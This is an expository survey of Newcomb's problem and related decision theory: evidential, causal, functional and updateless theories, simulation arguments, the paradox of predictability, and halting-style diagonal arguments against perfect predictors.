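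The most questionable assumption may be that the simulated person cares about the real person's money. The simulation will probably end soon after the choice, so she will never spend any of it. If she doesn't care what the real person gets, her choice makes no difference to her when she is the simulation, and she should decide as if she were real. EDT then recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both, as in the original problem. Neal finds such indifference bizarre because her thoughts are nearly identical to the real person's and, for all she knows, she is that person. He adds that we care about our future selves, who are also only people very like us. And if the agent already planned to give the money to charity, it wouldn't matter which instance she was.

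These are good reasons for most people to care, but they fit badly with the usual statement of the problem. Under Neal's own conditions, each participant cares only about the money she receives, so the argument has to count the two instances as a single participant. A strictly selfish agent who counts them as two people has no causal reason to one-box.

### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor whose simulations are unreliable might run several and go with the majority. Neal works out what happens with three if every instance, real or simulated, independently one-boxes with probability p. The probability that at least two of the three simulations one-box is

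q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the real person's expected payoff is

u = 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p)

The expected payoff is highest at p ≈ 0.99983, where it is $1,000,000.08. By two-boxing about once in 6,000 times, the agent gains an average of eight cents over always one-boxing. A single two-boxing choice among three simulations doesn't change the majority, so such rare two-boxing almost never empties the box, and the real agent earns an extra $1,000 whenever she two-boxes. With only one simulation, the agent would lose the million whenever the simulation two-boxed, so she would do best to always one-box.

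An agent using CDT can reach the same answer while deliberating. There are three simulations and one real person, so she is real with probability ¼. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The gain from one-boxing is therefore

−¼ × 1,000 + ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000

which is zero at p ≈ 0.99983. If p rises above this, two-boxing looks better, and if it falls slightly below, one-boxing does, so she has no reason to move away from it. Neal concludes that it is a mistake to treat the real and simulated people as one person who must always make the same choice.

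The formula can also lead the agent to two-box. If she expects every other instance to two-box, p is zero and her own choice can't change the majority. One-boxing is then worth $250 less than two-boxing, so she two-boxes, as do all the others, and the real person leaves with $1,000. Two-boxing is ratifiable here, meaning it still looks best to an agent who is sure she will do it. Cooper and colleagues recall a theorem that, for exact copies like these, the policy that looks best in advance is always ratifiable for a CDT agent with suitable beliefs about which copy she may be. But it need not be the only ratifiable policy. With several simulations, CDT therefore permits the agent to one-box almost always, but doesn't guarantee that she will.

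### The same decision procedure in two places

Another defence of one-boxing works even if the agent is certain that she is the real person. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, start from the idea that two physical systems can carry out the same calculation. Two working calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if their designs differ and neither affects the other. If the predictor has an accurate model of how the agent decides, they argue, her decision procedure has a "twin" inside the predictor's mind. The twin need not be conscious or share her memories, because it only has to give the same answer about how many boxes to take.

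Functional decision theory, or FDT, tells the agent to treat her choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and to ask which output would have the best results. She takes into account every place where something computes that function. In the notation used for EDT and CDT, and with f for the function, she values an act by

W(a) = Σₛ P(s, supposing that f outputs a) · u(a, s)

Yudkowsky and Soares use a predictor that is right 99% of the time. If the agent supposes that f outputs one-boxing, she also supposes that the predictor's model very probably did too, so the box is 99% likely to be full. By this reasoning, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, the same figures that EDT gives.

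FDT and EDT disagree in the smoking case, where Yudkowsky and Soares make the common cause a lesion instead of a gene. The lesion doesn't model anybody's reasoning, so supposing that f outputs smoking doesn't change an FDT agent's probability of cancer, and she smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction by imagining a CDT agent who can bind herself in advance. She would commit to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, because this would cause it to fill the box, but she would refuse to commit to not smoking, because that wouldn't prevent the cancer. A predictor that looks only at a trait such as T seems closer to the lesion than to the second calculator, so FDT should recommend taking both boxes against it, at least if the people it surveyed didn't decide the same way as the agent.

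FDT also differs from the simulation argument in what the agent can affect. Cooper and colleagues point out that in the simulation argument, she affects either the real choice or the prediction, depending on which instance she is. In theories like FDT she affects both, though in a sense of "affects" that causal decision theorists reject.

### Supposing the impossible

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz objects that FDT never explains how to work out the probabilities in its formula. A mathematical function has only one output for a given input, so if f in fact outputs one-boxing, supposing that it outputs two-boxing is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7337 rather than 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the supposition is impossible and leave open how to treat it. Schwarz knows of no good model of such suppositions and gives three reasons for concern.

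Mathematicians sometimes suppose something impossible, such as that there is a largest prime number, in order to derive a contradiction. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions worked like this, then supposing that f outputs two-boxing would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

The agent's probabilities may also become incoherent. She presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic while she makes the supposition, but basic arithmetic implies that the supposition is false. She would then be certain of both arithmetic and a supposition it rules out, which the laws of probability forbid.

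Schwarz's remaining concern is what the agent should hold fixed when it imagines f giving a different output. Suppose f outputs one thing in Newcomb's problem and another in some different problem. If the agent imagines changing the first output and the second changes too, FDT may recommend an act in Newcomb's problem because of the benefits of a different act in the other problem.

The calculator example leaves these questions open. Someone who sees 7336 on one calculator can infer that the other shows it too, but this inference relies on ordinary evidence, which EDT already uses. FDT requires a way to determine what the second calculator would show if the sum had a different answer.

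Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causal decision theory also asks the agent to suppose something impossible, since she must imagine acting differently while the output of her decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies this, saying that when he imagines taking one box, he imagines that his decision function outputs one-boxing. He also suggests avoiding the impossible supposition by having the agent suppose that she is the kind of agent who one-boxes in this problem, which is an ordinary possibility. That seems to be enough for Newcomb's problem, because the predictor examined her and based its prediction on what it found. But causal decision theorists already grant that it pays to be that kind of agent, and they still take both boxes. Researchers have also tried to avoid impossible suppositions by having programs prove things about their own outputs.

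Schwarz also thinks FDT can give terrible advice. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, though he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had advised against having children, the man would probably not have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. A follower of CDT in his place would remain childless and have a much better life.

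A reader of Schwarz's blog replied that the example is impossible if each father is certain to choose as his son does. Every father's reasoning would depend on his own father's, without end, and the first one would have had no reason to have a child. Schwarz answered that he meant each father is only likely to choose as his son does, so the example is possible. He agreed that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better on average than purely selfish followers of CDT, but he couldn't see any statistical sense in which they do better in this case.

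Another defender responded to Schwarz's case of a blackmailer who can predict which victims will pay. The defender argued that a blackmail victim may be only a hypothetical version of herself, whose refusal to pay explains why the real blackmail never happens. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he chose could make him merely hypothetical. This reply is weaker if the blackmailer predicts by running conscious simulations, but FDT is supposed to work without them. None of these replies gives a rule for calculating what would follow from an impossible output.

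### When the model is only approximate

Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the link between prediction and act but doesn't remove it. They compare such a model to a calculator that a cosmic ray may have disturbed. They don't say how much weaker the link becomes, but Cooper and colleagues show how to measure it for a predictor that is right 75% of the time. They imagine that the predictor tosses a coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor simulates the agent and copies the simulation's choice, so it is always right. If the coin lands heads, the predictor fills the box at random, so it is right half the time.

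The agent must now estimate the probability that she is the simulation. "Halfers" say that seeing the boxes gives her no evidence about the coin, since she would see them either way. The probability of tails stays at ½, and she splits it equally between being the real person and being the simulation, so she is the simulation with probability ¼. "Thirders" count the instances she would expect over many repetitions. Heads produces one instance and tails produces two, one of which is the simulation, so the probability is ⅓. Under CDT, the expected gain from one-boxing rather than two-boxing is $249,250 for a halfer and about $332,667 for a thirder.

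The thirder's figure of $332,667 agrees with a calculation from outside. Here, the probability that the box is full when the agent one-boxes with probability p is F(p) = ¼ + p/2. Always one-boxing therefore has an expected payoff of $750,000 and always two-boxing $251,000. The difference is $499,000, which is $332,667 multiplied by 1.5, the average number of instances.

The slope of F is therefore a natural measure of how strongly the prediction depends on the agent. The slope is 1 for a perfect simulation, ½ for the coin-tossing predictor, and 0 for a predictor that ignores the agent. One-boxing is the better policy when the slope is above 0.001. If F is a straight line and the predictor is equally accurate for both choices, a slope above 0.001 corresponds to an accuracy above 0.5005, which is the same threshold as for EDT.

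The slope can also vary with p. Cooper and colleagues consider an agent whose twin usually acts as she does but is more indecisive, so that F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. The agent can model the twin as running three simulations of her, then following the majority with probability 5/6 and doing the opposite otherwise. The slope is 1 when p is ½ and zero when p is 0 or 1. A small change in the agent's policy therefore affects the twin most when the agent is undecided, and hardly at all when she is nearly certain what to do.

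Cooper and colleagues prove that models based on simulation can approximate any continuous F as closely as one likes. If F has jumps, then in some cases no reasonable view about which copy the agent might be makes CDT compatible with the best policy. Nozick's original rules include such a jump, because his predictor leaves the box empty if the agent randomises at all.

But the slope doesn't show what kind of dependence it measures. For Cooper and colleagues, F describes what the agent's policy is evidence for. A predictor that read her DNA at birth could have the same F as one that tosses a coin and sometimes simulates her, but with the DNA reader, CDT would recommend two-boxing at any time after her birth. The agent therefore can't tell from a predictor's accuracy alone how much control she has over the prediction.

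The source of the predictor's errors also matters. In Neal's table, the predictor errs only when the two instances choose differently, so its accuracy has no effect on CDT's calculation. Suppose instead that the simulation is perfect but a careless assistant fills a quarter of the boxes wrongly. One-boxing by the simulated person then raises the chance of a full box from 25% to 75%, and the advantage of one-boxing under CDT falls from $499,500 to $249,500. The assistant's mistakes affect everyone equally, so they give the agent no reason to think that the simulation misrepresents her in particular. Neal contrasts such mistakes with a simulation that fails whenever a participant thinks of one particular argument. An agent who has just thought of that argument should doubt that the simulation reproduced her reasoning, even if the predictor is right about nearly everyone else.

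## What changes when the agent learns the prediction

So far, the agent has chosen without knowing the prediction. If she learns it, she can react to it, and a prediction that would have been right if kept secret may turn out wrong. In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven described an agent who does the opposite of whatever anyone predicts, and philosophers have since debated the case as the paradox of predictability. It is most puzzling in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature settle everything later. A well-informed predictor in such a world should be able to predict any act, yet this agent, once told the prediction, can apparently prove it wrong every time.

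### Predictions that come true when the agent hears them

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce the puzzle to a few equations. At time t₁ a predictor must write down 0 or 1, and the number has to match what an agent will choose at a later time t₂. Let P be the prediction, A the act, and U₀ the state of the universe at some time before both. In a deterministic universe, U₀ settles both of them:

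P = g(U₀)

A = h(U₀)

Here g and h describe how the laws of nature lead from the starting state to the prediction and to the act. Now add an external predictor, which watches from outside the universe, and call its forecast P*. Its task is

P* = A

It can always succeed, since it only has to work out A and set P* to the same value. There are three equations and three unknowns. An embedded predictor has to satisfy

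P = A

and this time there are three equations but only two unknowns. The first two equations have already fixed P and A. Whether the two values are equal depends on the details of the universe, and determinism alone doesn't guarantee it.

If the agent hears the prediction, her act may depend on it. Write f for her response, so that A = f(P). The prediction then comes true only if

P = f(P)

A prediction that satisfies this equation is consistent, meaning it is still right after the agent reacts to it. Mathematicians call this a fixed point of f. An agent with two options can respond to a forecast in four ways.

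| What the agent does | Her response | Consistent predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses 0 whatever she hears | f(P) = 0 | 0 |
| Chooses 1 whatever she hears | f(P) = 1 | 1 |
| Does what she hears she will do | f(P) = P | 0 and 1 |
| Does the opposite of what she hears | f(P) = not-P | None |

Rummens and Cuypers call an agent who always goes along with the forecast a "fatalist", and any forecast about her comes true. They call her opposite, who always defies the forecast, "contrapredictive", a term they take from Scriven. A contrapredictive agent needs no special kind of free will, since even a program that prints 1 when it receives 0, and 0 when it receives 1, is contrapredictive.

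More knowledge doesn't help the predictor against the agent. Suppose it writes 0 whenever it can't find a consistent answer. She will then choose 1, and everyone, including the predictor, can know this in advance. But writing 1 instead would also fail, because she would respond by choosing 0. Rummens and Cuypers also fix the time of the forecast, so that the predictor can't succeed by waiting until she has no time to react.

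An external predictor foresees the whole episode. It predicts that the embedded predictor will write 0 and that the agent will then choose 1, so its own forecast is P* = 1, which is correct. The agent can't defy this forecast, because she would have to make A = not-P*, and since P* = A, that would require A = not-A. An embedded predictor can also be right about her if it doesn't reveal its forecast and she can't work it out on her own.

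Rummens and Cuypers think that equations of the form P = f(P) generally have no solution. That seems too pessimistic for a single forecast, since three of the four responses in the table allow at least one consistent prediction. With n options there are nⁿ possible responses, and (n − 1)ⁿ of them allow no consistent prediction. The share that allow none is a quarter for two options and rises towards about 37% as the number of options grows. People don't pick their responses at random, but the equation alone doesn't imply that a solution is usually missing.

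Their view is more plausible for a long series of forecasts. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that someone could read a book containing the whole story of his life and then live exactly as it describes. Every forecast in the book would have to be a fixed point of the reader's response to it. If he responded at random to a hundred forecasts with two options each, the chance that a correct book could exist would be (¾)¹⁰⁰, less than one in a trillion.

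Many everyday forecasts avoid the problem because their effects on what they predict are negligible. An astronomer's calculations physically influence Jupiter's orbit, but far too little to matter. The effects can be significant when a forecast is about people who can hear it. Published election forecasts, for instance, affect who votes.

### What stops a perfect predictor

The equation proves that a predictor will fail against a contrapredictive agent, but it doesn't show what the predictor is missing. A predictor that knew the laws of nature and the complete state of the world could apparently deduce what the agent will do, and a correct deduction can't produce a false forecast.

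Ismael (2019) argues in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that no predictor inside the world could have all the information it needs. In Newtonian physics, no list of past events settles what happens next, because something that isn't on the list could interfere. The predictor would also have to know that its list was complete, which it can't learn by observation. In relativity, no influence travels faster than light. Because the agent acts after the forecast, influences that were still too far away for the predictor to detect when it made the forecast can reach her before she acts.

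Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, replies that a lucky guess would be enough. A predictor in a Newtonian world might collect every fact about some past moment. It can't know that the collection is complete, but it stops looking and correctly assumes that it is. Its deduction should then be correct too, yet the agent will prove it wrong.

Dorst prefers Ismael's earlier explanation. On the "Humean" view of laws, a law of nature is a summary of everything that ever happens, and it doesn't make anything happen. The summary has to cover the forecast and the agent's defiance of it. A predictor that reasoned correctly from true facts and still got the answer wrong can't have had the right summary, because the right one includes its mistake. Dorst concedes that this explanation works only if the future doesn't exist yet, since otherwise the complete summary would already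 be there for the predictor to guess.

Dorst also accepts that there may be nothing to explain beyond the logical impossibility of a correct forecast. An agent who is deciding what to do needs no further explanation, because which predictions are consistent depends on her response f, whatever physics produces it.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

An agent can also learn the prediction by looking. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of Newcomb's problem, due to Gary Drescher (2006), in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see whether the million is there before she chooses.

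The original rule for filling the box now fails for some agents. An agent who would take both boxes on seeing the million, but only one on seeing an empty box, makes either prediction false. Drescher's rule avoids this problem by having the predictor put in the million if and only if it expects that the agent would take one box on seeing both full. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains that the prediction then depends only on what the agent would do in that situation. The predictor can be right about this even if the agent never sees two full boxes.

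A policy in this problem specifies what the agent does if the box is full and what she does if it is empty. The table compares the four policies under Drescher's rule and the original rule, assuming the predictor is never wrong.

| If full, if empty | Drescher's rule | Prediction must match the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| One box, one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One box, two boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
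| Two boxes, one box | $0 | No consistent prediction |
| Two boxes, two boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Under Drescher's rule, every policy has exactly one outcome. An agent who would take one box on seeing the million finds it there, whatever she would have done on seeing an empty box. An agent who would take both boxes on seeing the million finds the box empty. She then gets $1,000 if she takes both boxes and nothing if she takes only the empty one.

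If the prediction has to match the actual choice, the four policies correspond to the four responses to a spoken forecast. The agent who takes one box if the million is there and both if it isn't is a fatalist. The predictor will be right whether it puts the million in or leaves it out, so the rules of the problem don't determine how much she gets. The agent who does the reverse is contrapredictive, so a predictor that must always be right cannot offer her the boxes.

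Changing the rule again changes the best policy. Suppose the predictor puts the million in the box if and only if it expects the agent to take only that box when she sees it empty. The contrapredictive agent then finds the box full and takes both boxes, earning $1,001,000, more than any other policy earns. Leaving the $1,000 after seeing the million is a good policy only if the million depends on doing so.

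EDT and CDT disagree about the original problem, but both recommend taking both boxes in Drescher's. An agent who can see the million gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. EDT no longer favors one-boxing, because her choice can't be evidence about the contents of a box she can see into. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, most people also favor two-boxing here. But Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that few of the one-boxers among his undergraduates followed EDT. They thought a commitment to one-boxing would make the million likely to be there, and after some discussion many agreed that this also supports one-boxing when the boxes are transparent.

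Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about what the agent would do on seeing the million. If she would take both boxes, and would also take both on finding one empty, her expected winnings before she sees anything are

0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

If she would take one box on seeing the million and both otherwise, they are

0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

MacDermott and colleagues point out that a follower of either EDT or CDT would bind herself in advance to take one box if she could. The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument therefore counts against EDT here as well as CDT.

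FDT recommends taking one box even when the agent can see the million, because the predictor forecast what her decision function outputs when she sees a full box. If she supposes that it outputs two-boxing, she also supposes that the predictor probably foresaw this and left the box empty, in which case she would be looking at an empty box.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend this advice with a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A woman is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Under both EDT and CDT, she should not pay once she is safe. If she can foresee this, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her behind. If being rescued is worth $1,000,000 to her, the payoffs are the same as in Drescher's problem, and arriving in the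 city corresponds to seeing a full box.

Many people think the hitchhiker should pay but that the agent in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that these people are responding to how the stories are told, since Newcomb's problem emphasizes the money left behind and the hitchhiker's story emphasizes the death in the desert. They also mention that refusing to pay would betray someone who saved your life. This moral difference may justify the different answers. A hitchhiker who values keeping her word has a reason to pay that has nothing to do with prediction, while the agent in Newcomb's problem has made the predictor no promise.

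### How a predictor can steer the agent

If an agent would fulfill more than one prediction after hearing it, the predictor can steer her by choosing which one to tell her. But as Demski and Garrabrant point out, the agent chooses how she would respond to each prediction, and she can choose responses that benefit her.

Ismael describes an extreme case of the predictor's freedom, in which a machine is asked what answer it is about to display. Anything it displays will be true, so if it only has to be truthful, it can choose the answer whose effects it prefers. Ismael gives less artificial examples in *The Open Universe*, such as an influential analyst's favourable forecast that drives up a share price. If an unfavourable forecast would have driven the price down, the analyst could be right either way and publish whichever forecast made her more money.

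Newcomb's predictor has this kind of freedom when its forecast must match the agent's actual choice and she would take one box if she saw the million but both if she didn't. If the predictor would rather save its money, it can forecast that she will take both boxes and leave the box empty. She then takes both, so the forecast is correct.

She can prevent this by resolving to take one box whatever she sees. If the predictor left the box empty, she would take only that box and prove the forecast wrong, so a predictor that has to be right must put the million in. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions they hear, even in a deterministic world. Her policy uses that control to go along with a forecast of one-boxing, which she wants, and to defy a forecast of two-boxing.

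The resolution costs her nothing if the predictor is never wrong, because she never sees an empty box. If the predictor is fallible, she will sometimes find an empty box and leave with nothing instead of $1,000. The resolution also works only if the predictor knows about it, because a predictor that expects her to take the $1,000 when she sees an empty box has no reason to fill the box.

Even a truthful predictor can exploit an agent by choosing when to speak. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a woman who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

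- She has no termites, and she will pay.
- She has termites, and she won't pay.

She learns all this from the letter and knows that the predictor is honest. Under EDT, she should pay because, given that she has the letter, paying would show that the house is sound, and refusing would show that it has termites. Under CDT, she should refuse because paying does not affect whether the house has termites.

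Refusing is also the better policy. Let t be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. If her policy is to pay, she receives the letter only when the house is sound, and her expected loss is 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t). If her policy is to refuse, her expected loss is 1,000,000t. With t at 1%, paying costs her an extra $990 on average and doesn't make termites any less likely. Being nearly certain that she will pay doesn't help a follower of EDT, because refusing would still be proof of termites.

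### Choosing the policy before the evidence

Updateless decision theory, or UDT, makes the comparison of policies into a general rule. Wei Dai proposed it in 2009. An agent who follows UDT does whatever the policy that looked best before she observed anything tells her to do. Let w stand for a way the world might be, π for a policy, P(w) for the probability she gave to w before she observed anything, and u(w, π) for what she gets in w if π is her policy. She chooses the policy with the highest value of

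Σ_w P(w) · u(w, π)

The payoff u(w, π) includes the effects of any predictor that forecasts how the agent would act under π. In Drescher's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, the best policy is to take one box if she sees the million and both if she doesn't, which has an expected payoff of $990,010. She follows this policy even after seeing the million.

The agent still uses what she sees, because her policy specifies one act when the box is full and another when it is empty. But what she sees doesn't affect the probabilities she uses to compare policies. MacDermott and colleagues show that two changes turn an ordinary decision theory into this one. The agent must choose a decision rule instead of a single act, and she must stop conditioning on her observations.

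The transparent boxes show why a follower of CDT would need to make both changes. If she compared rules but still took it as given that the box is full, she would have the million under every rule, and taking both boxes would win by $1,000. If she ignored what she saw but still compared single acts, she would be back in the original Newcomb problem, where CDT also recommends taking both. FDT makes similar changes, and in the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent also compares whole policies.

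UDT can matter even when nobody tells the agent about a prediction. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars, so she wants p to be low. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is High.

These losses make it best for Bob to state the probability he believes, b. If he states p, his expected loss is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p², which is smallest when p = b. He is in the next room and can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks. They play only once.

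Suppose Alice draws a Low card. If she shows it, Bob says zero and she loses nothing. But if she is the sort of player who shows Low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is High. She would then lose a dollar whenever she drew a High card, whether or not she showed it.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a Low card | Loss with a High card | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
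| Show only Low | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show only High | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Always show | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |

If she never shows her card, Bob can't do better than p = ½, and she loses (½)² dollars, or 25 cents, whatever she draws. Every other policy in the table lets him work out the card. Showing Low cards half of the time would raise her expected loss to about 33 cents. Under UDT, she therefore keeps her card hidden, even when it is Low.

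Bob is a predictor in the relevant sense because what he says about a hidden card depends on what he expects Alice to do with each card. If Alice shows a Low card, she can't assume that Bob would have learned nothing from her silence had the card been High, because he would have foreseen that she shows Low cards.

### Losing money for the sake of a policy

The main objection to UDT is that it can require an agent to accept a loss she knows she could avoid. Alice can see that her card is Low, and showing it would save her 25 cents. A policy of hiding Low cards would have helped her if she had drawn a High card, but she knows she didn't. They won't play again, so she has no reputation to protect. The agent who leaves $1,000 in a transparent box is in a similar position, except that her policy may explain why the million is there, whereas Alice's policy has brought her nothing this time.

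Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to act as if you had done so. Binding yourself takes foresight and may cost money, and an agent who does what she would have wanted to commit herself to do gets the same benefit without the expense. They add that a rational agent shouldn't expect to be worse off for learning something. In Drescher's problem, a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold, because she takes one box when she can't see the million and both when she can.

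They also think a correct theory of rational choice should recommend its own use. CDT doesn't, since it advises an agent who expects to meet predictors to stop following it beforehand. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept this and hold that it can be rational to plan one thing and then do another.

Schwarz accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that an ideally rational agent would bind herself to one-boxing if she knew about the problem before the predictor made its forecast. But he denies that she would later decide to take one box. The commitment would have turned her into something like an automaton, and she would carry out her plan without deciding anything. An agent who is still free to choose, and can see that taking both boxes gives her more, can't rationally leave the $1,000 behind.

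This is the same dispute as in the original problem, since causal decision theorists already grant that being a one-boxer makes an agent richer. Yudkowsky and Soares can add that an agent who reasons this way in front of an accurate predictor will rarely see the million. But once she does see it, that gives her no further reason to leave the $1,000 unless she already accepts that she should judge policies rather than acts.

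Schwarz also questions whether one-boxers do better overall. In a problem he calls Newcomb's Revenge, the agent faces the usual two boxes, but a demon has tried to find out what she would do in the original Newcomb problem. The demon leaves the opaque box empty if she would one-box there and puts a million dollars in it if she would two-box. Everybody should take both boxes in the Revenge, because the forecast is only about the original problem. Agents who would one-box in the original problem get $1,000, and agents who would two-box get $1,001,000.

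UDT can take the Revenge into account, because it compares policies across every situation the agent might face. Let n be her earlier probability of meeting Newcomb's problem and r her probability of meeting the Revenge, and suppose that the predictor and the demon are never wrong. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem gains her $999,000 there and costs her $1,000,000 in the Revenge. It is the better policy if

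999,000n > 1,000,000r

that is, if she thought Newcomb's problem at least slightly more likely than the Revenge. UDT therefore doesn't always favour one-boxing. Its advice depends on what the agent expected of the world before she knew which problem she was in.

A reader of Schwarz's blog argued that we face problems like Newcomb's all the time, whenever people decide whether to trust us, but rarely meet vengeful demons. Schwarz answered that such problems look common only if people care only about money or pleasure. Real people also care about integrity, their reputation and the person they are dealing with, so they often have an ordinary reason to be trustworthy. This answer weakens the case for UDT as advice about everyday life, though it wouldn't help an agent who cared only about money.

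Demski and Garrabrant raise a different problem. UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation she might end up in. An agent smaller than her world can't do this. When she thinks of a possibility for the first time, she has no earlier probability for it and no policy that covers it. It is also unclear how far back she should go to choose her policy when she has learned something by calculation rather than observation.

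## The halting problem and the contest over computing power

An agent who can run the predictor's program can calculate the forecast herself and, if she is contrapredictive, do the opposite. Keeping the forecast secret therefore no longer protects the predictor. Turing used much the same trick in his proof about halting programs, and we can use that proof to work out how much trouble such an agent can cause.

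### The halting proof and an agent built from it

Some programs finish and others run forever. Suppose H is a program that always finishes and correctly reports, for any program p and input x, whether p halts on x. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the code of a program p and follows these steps:

1. Use H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own code.
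2. If H reports that p halts, loop forever.
3. If H reports that p doesn't halt, stop.

When D runs on its own code, it loops forever if H reports that it halts, and halts if H reports that it doesn't. H is wrong in both cases, so no program can correctly predict halting in every case. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It refutes a supposedly perfect predictor by constructing a program that consults the predictor and does the opposite of what it predicts.

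To apply the proof to Newcomb's problem, let T be a predictor that reads an agent's code and outputs 1 if it expects one-boxing and 2 if it expects two-boxing. This time D is an agent who contains a copy of T and has access to her own code, which programmers have standard ways of arranging. She runs T on herself and takes this number of boxes:

3 − T(D)

She takes two boxes if T outputs 1 and one box if T outputs 2. Any program that always gives a forecast is therefore wrong about at least one agent.

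A predictor that sometimes gives no forecast can avoid being wrong. The simplest one, S, runs the agent's program to the end and reports what she chose, so it is right about every agent who makes a choice. An agent who tries to defeat S by running it on herself starts a simulation of herself, which starts another simulation, and so on forever, so S never gives a forecast and she never takes a box. But S can't distinguish an agent who will never choose from one who is just slow, and Turing's theorem implies that no program can always do so.

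The argument constructs a different agent D for each predictor T, so it doesn't produce a single agent who defeats every predictor. If T always answers, D chooses after a finite number of steps, and S can predict her choice by running her program. If she takes both boxes, even a program that outputs 2 for everyone predicts her correctly.

The argument also doesn't show that Newcomb's predictor is impossible. The predictor only has to be right about the agents who face its boxes, not about every program that anyone could write. Few of those agents would value proving it wrong more than winning a million dollars.

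### Agents with a time limit

Suppose the agent must choose within N steps or leave with nothing. A predictor can then run her program for N steps and see what she does. Turing's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns whether a program will ever halt, not whether it halts within N steps.

If the predictor has a time limit too, a diagonal argument works again. When the predictor T never takes more than N steps, the agent D can run T and do the opposite of what it predicts in a few steps more than N. T is then wrong about D. A predictor with time for those extra steps can be right about D, but it will be wrong about some slightly slower agent, and the same is true for any longer time limit.

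Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a general result of this kind, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. Let f(n) be the number of steps a program may take on an input of length n. For any reasonable f and any substantially smaller limit g(n), some yes-or-no problem can be solved in about f(n) steps but not in g(n) steps. In the modern version, "substantially smaller" means that g(n) × log g(n) becomes negligible compared with f(n) as n grows. For example, some problems need more than n steps but no more than n².

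The proof uses a program that reads the code of another program p, runs p on that code for as long as the time limit allows, and outputs the opposite of p's answer. Any p that finishes in time disagrees with this program on at least one input. The logarithm is there because simulating a program from its code takes slightly longer than running it directly.

More time therefore allows a predictor to be right about more agents, but no finite amount is enough for all of them. A predictor can sometimes need less time than the agent. For example, an agent who counts to a billion and then takes both boxes is slow to run, but anyone who reads her program can see what she will do. The theorem implies only that for some families of agents no such shortcut works every time.

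### Scriven's unpredictable agent

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, used a similar argument to show that some human choices are unpredictable in principle. He began with forecasts that people infer from what others do. If an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver against collisions, the driver can tell that the agent expects another accident, and may drive more carefully. Scriven then considered a person who gets no such hint but can still work out the forecast.

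His proof requires three things of this person:

- She chooses rationally among two or more options.
- She gains more from surprising the predictor than she could lose by taking the worst option instead of the best.
- She knows what information the predictor has, and she can work out everything it implies about her choice before she has to make it.

Suppose the information correctly implies that she will choose some option. The predictor will forecast that option, she will work this out, and she will choose another. So either some of the information is false, or it doesn't imply any particular choice. Scriven thought this more serious than the familiar problem that announcing a forecast can make it false. He wrote that "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," and a predictor can usually keep a forecast secret.

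He noted that the person could be a computer, because the motive and the equal access to information are easy to program. If so, he argued, either determinism is false or it doesn't imply that every system is predictable.

Scriven also had to show that a person can defy any forecast. He proposed an experiment in which someone guesses aloud whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and Scriven does the opposite. An all-knowing predictor would also have to say left or right, so each guess has an even chance of matching what it would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024. This is good evidence that Scriven can defy a forecast he has heard, but it doesn't show that he could have calculated the forecast himself, which his proof requires.

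Scriven argued that the person can also defy an outside observer who tries to forecast the whole episode, if she knows what the observer knows. But he conceded that a predictor can succeed if it has information she doesn't know about, and that she can defy at most one fewer predictor than she has options. With two options, for example, she can't contradict two predictors who disagree. He compared his result to Gödel's theorem that every sufficiently strong and consistent system of arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Adding that statement as a new assumption leaves another unproved. Similarly, learning more about a person makes new forecasts possible, but she can then learn the same facts and defy those forecasts too.

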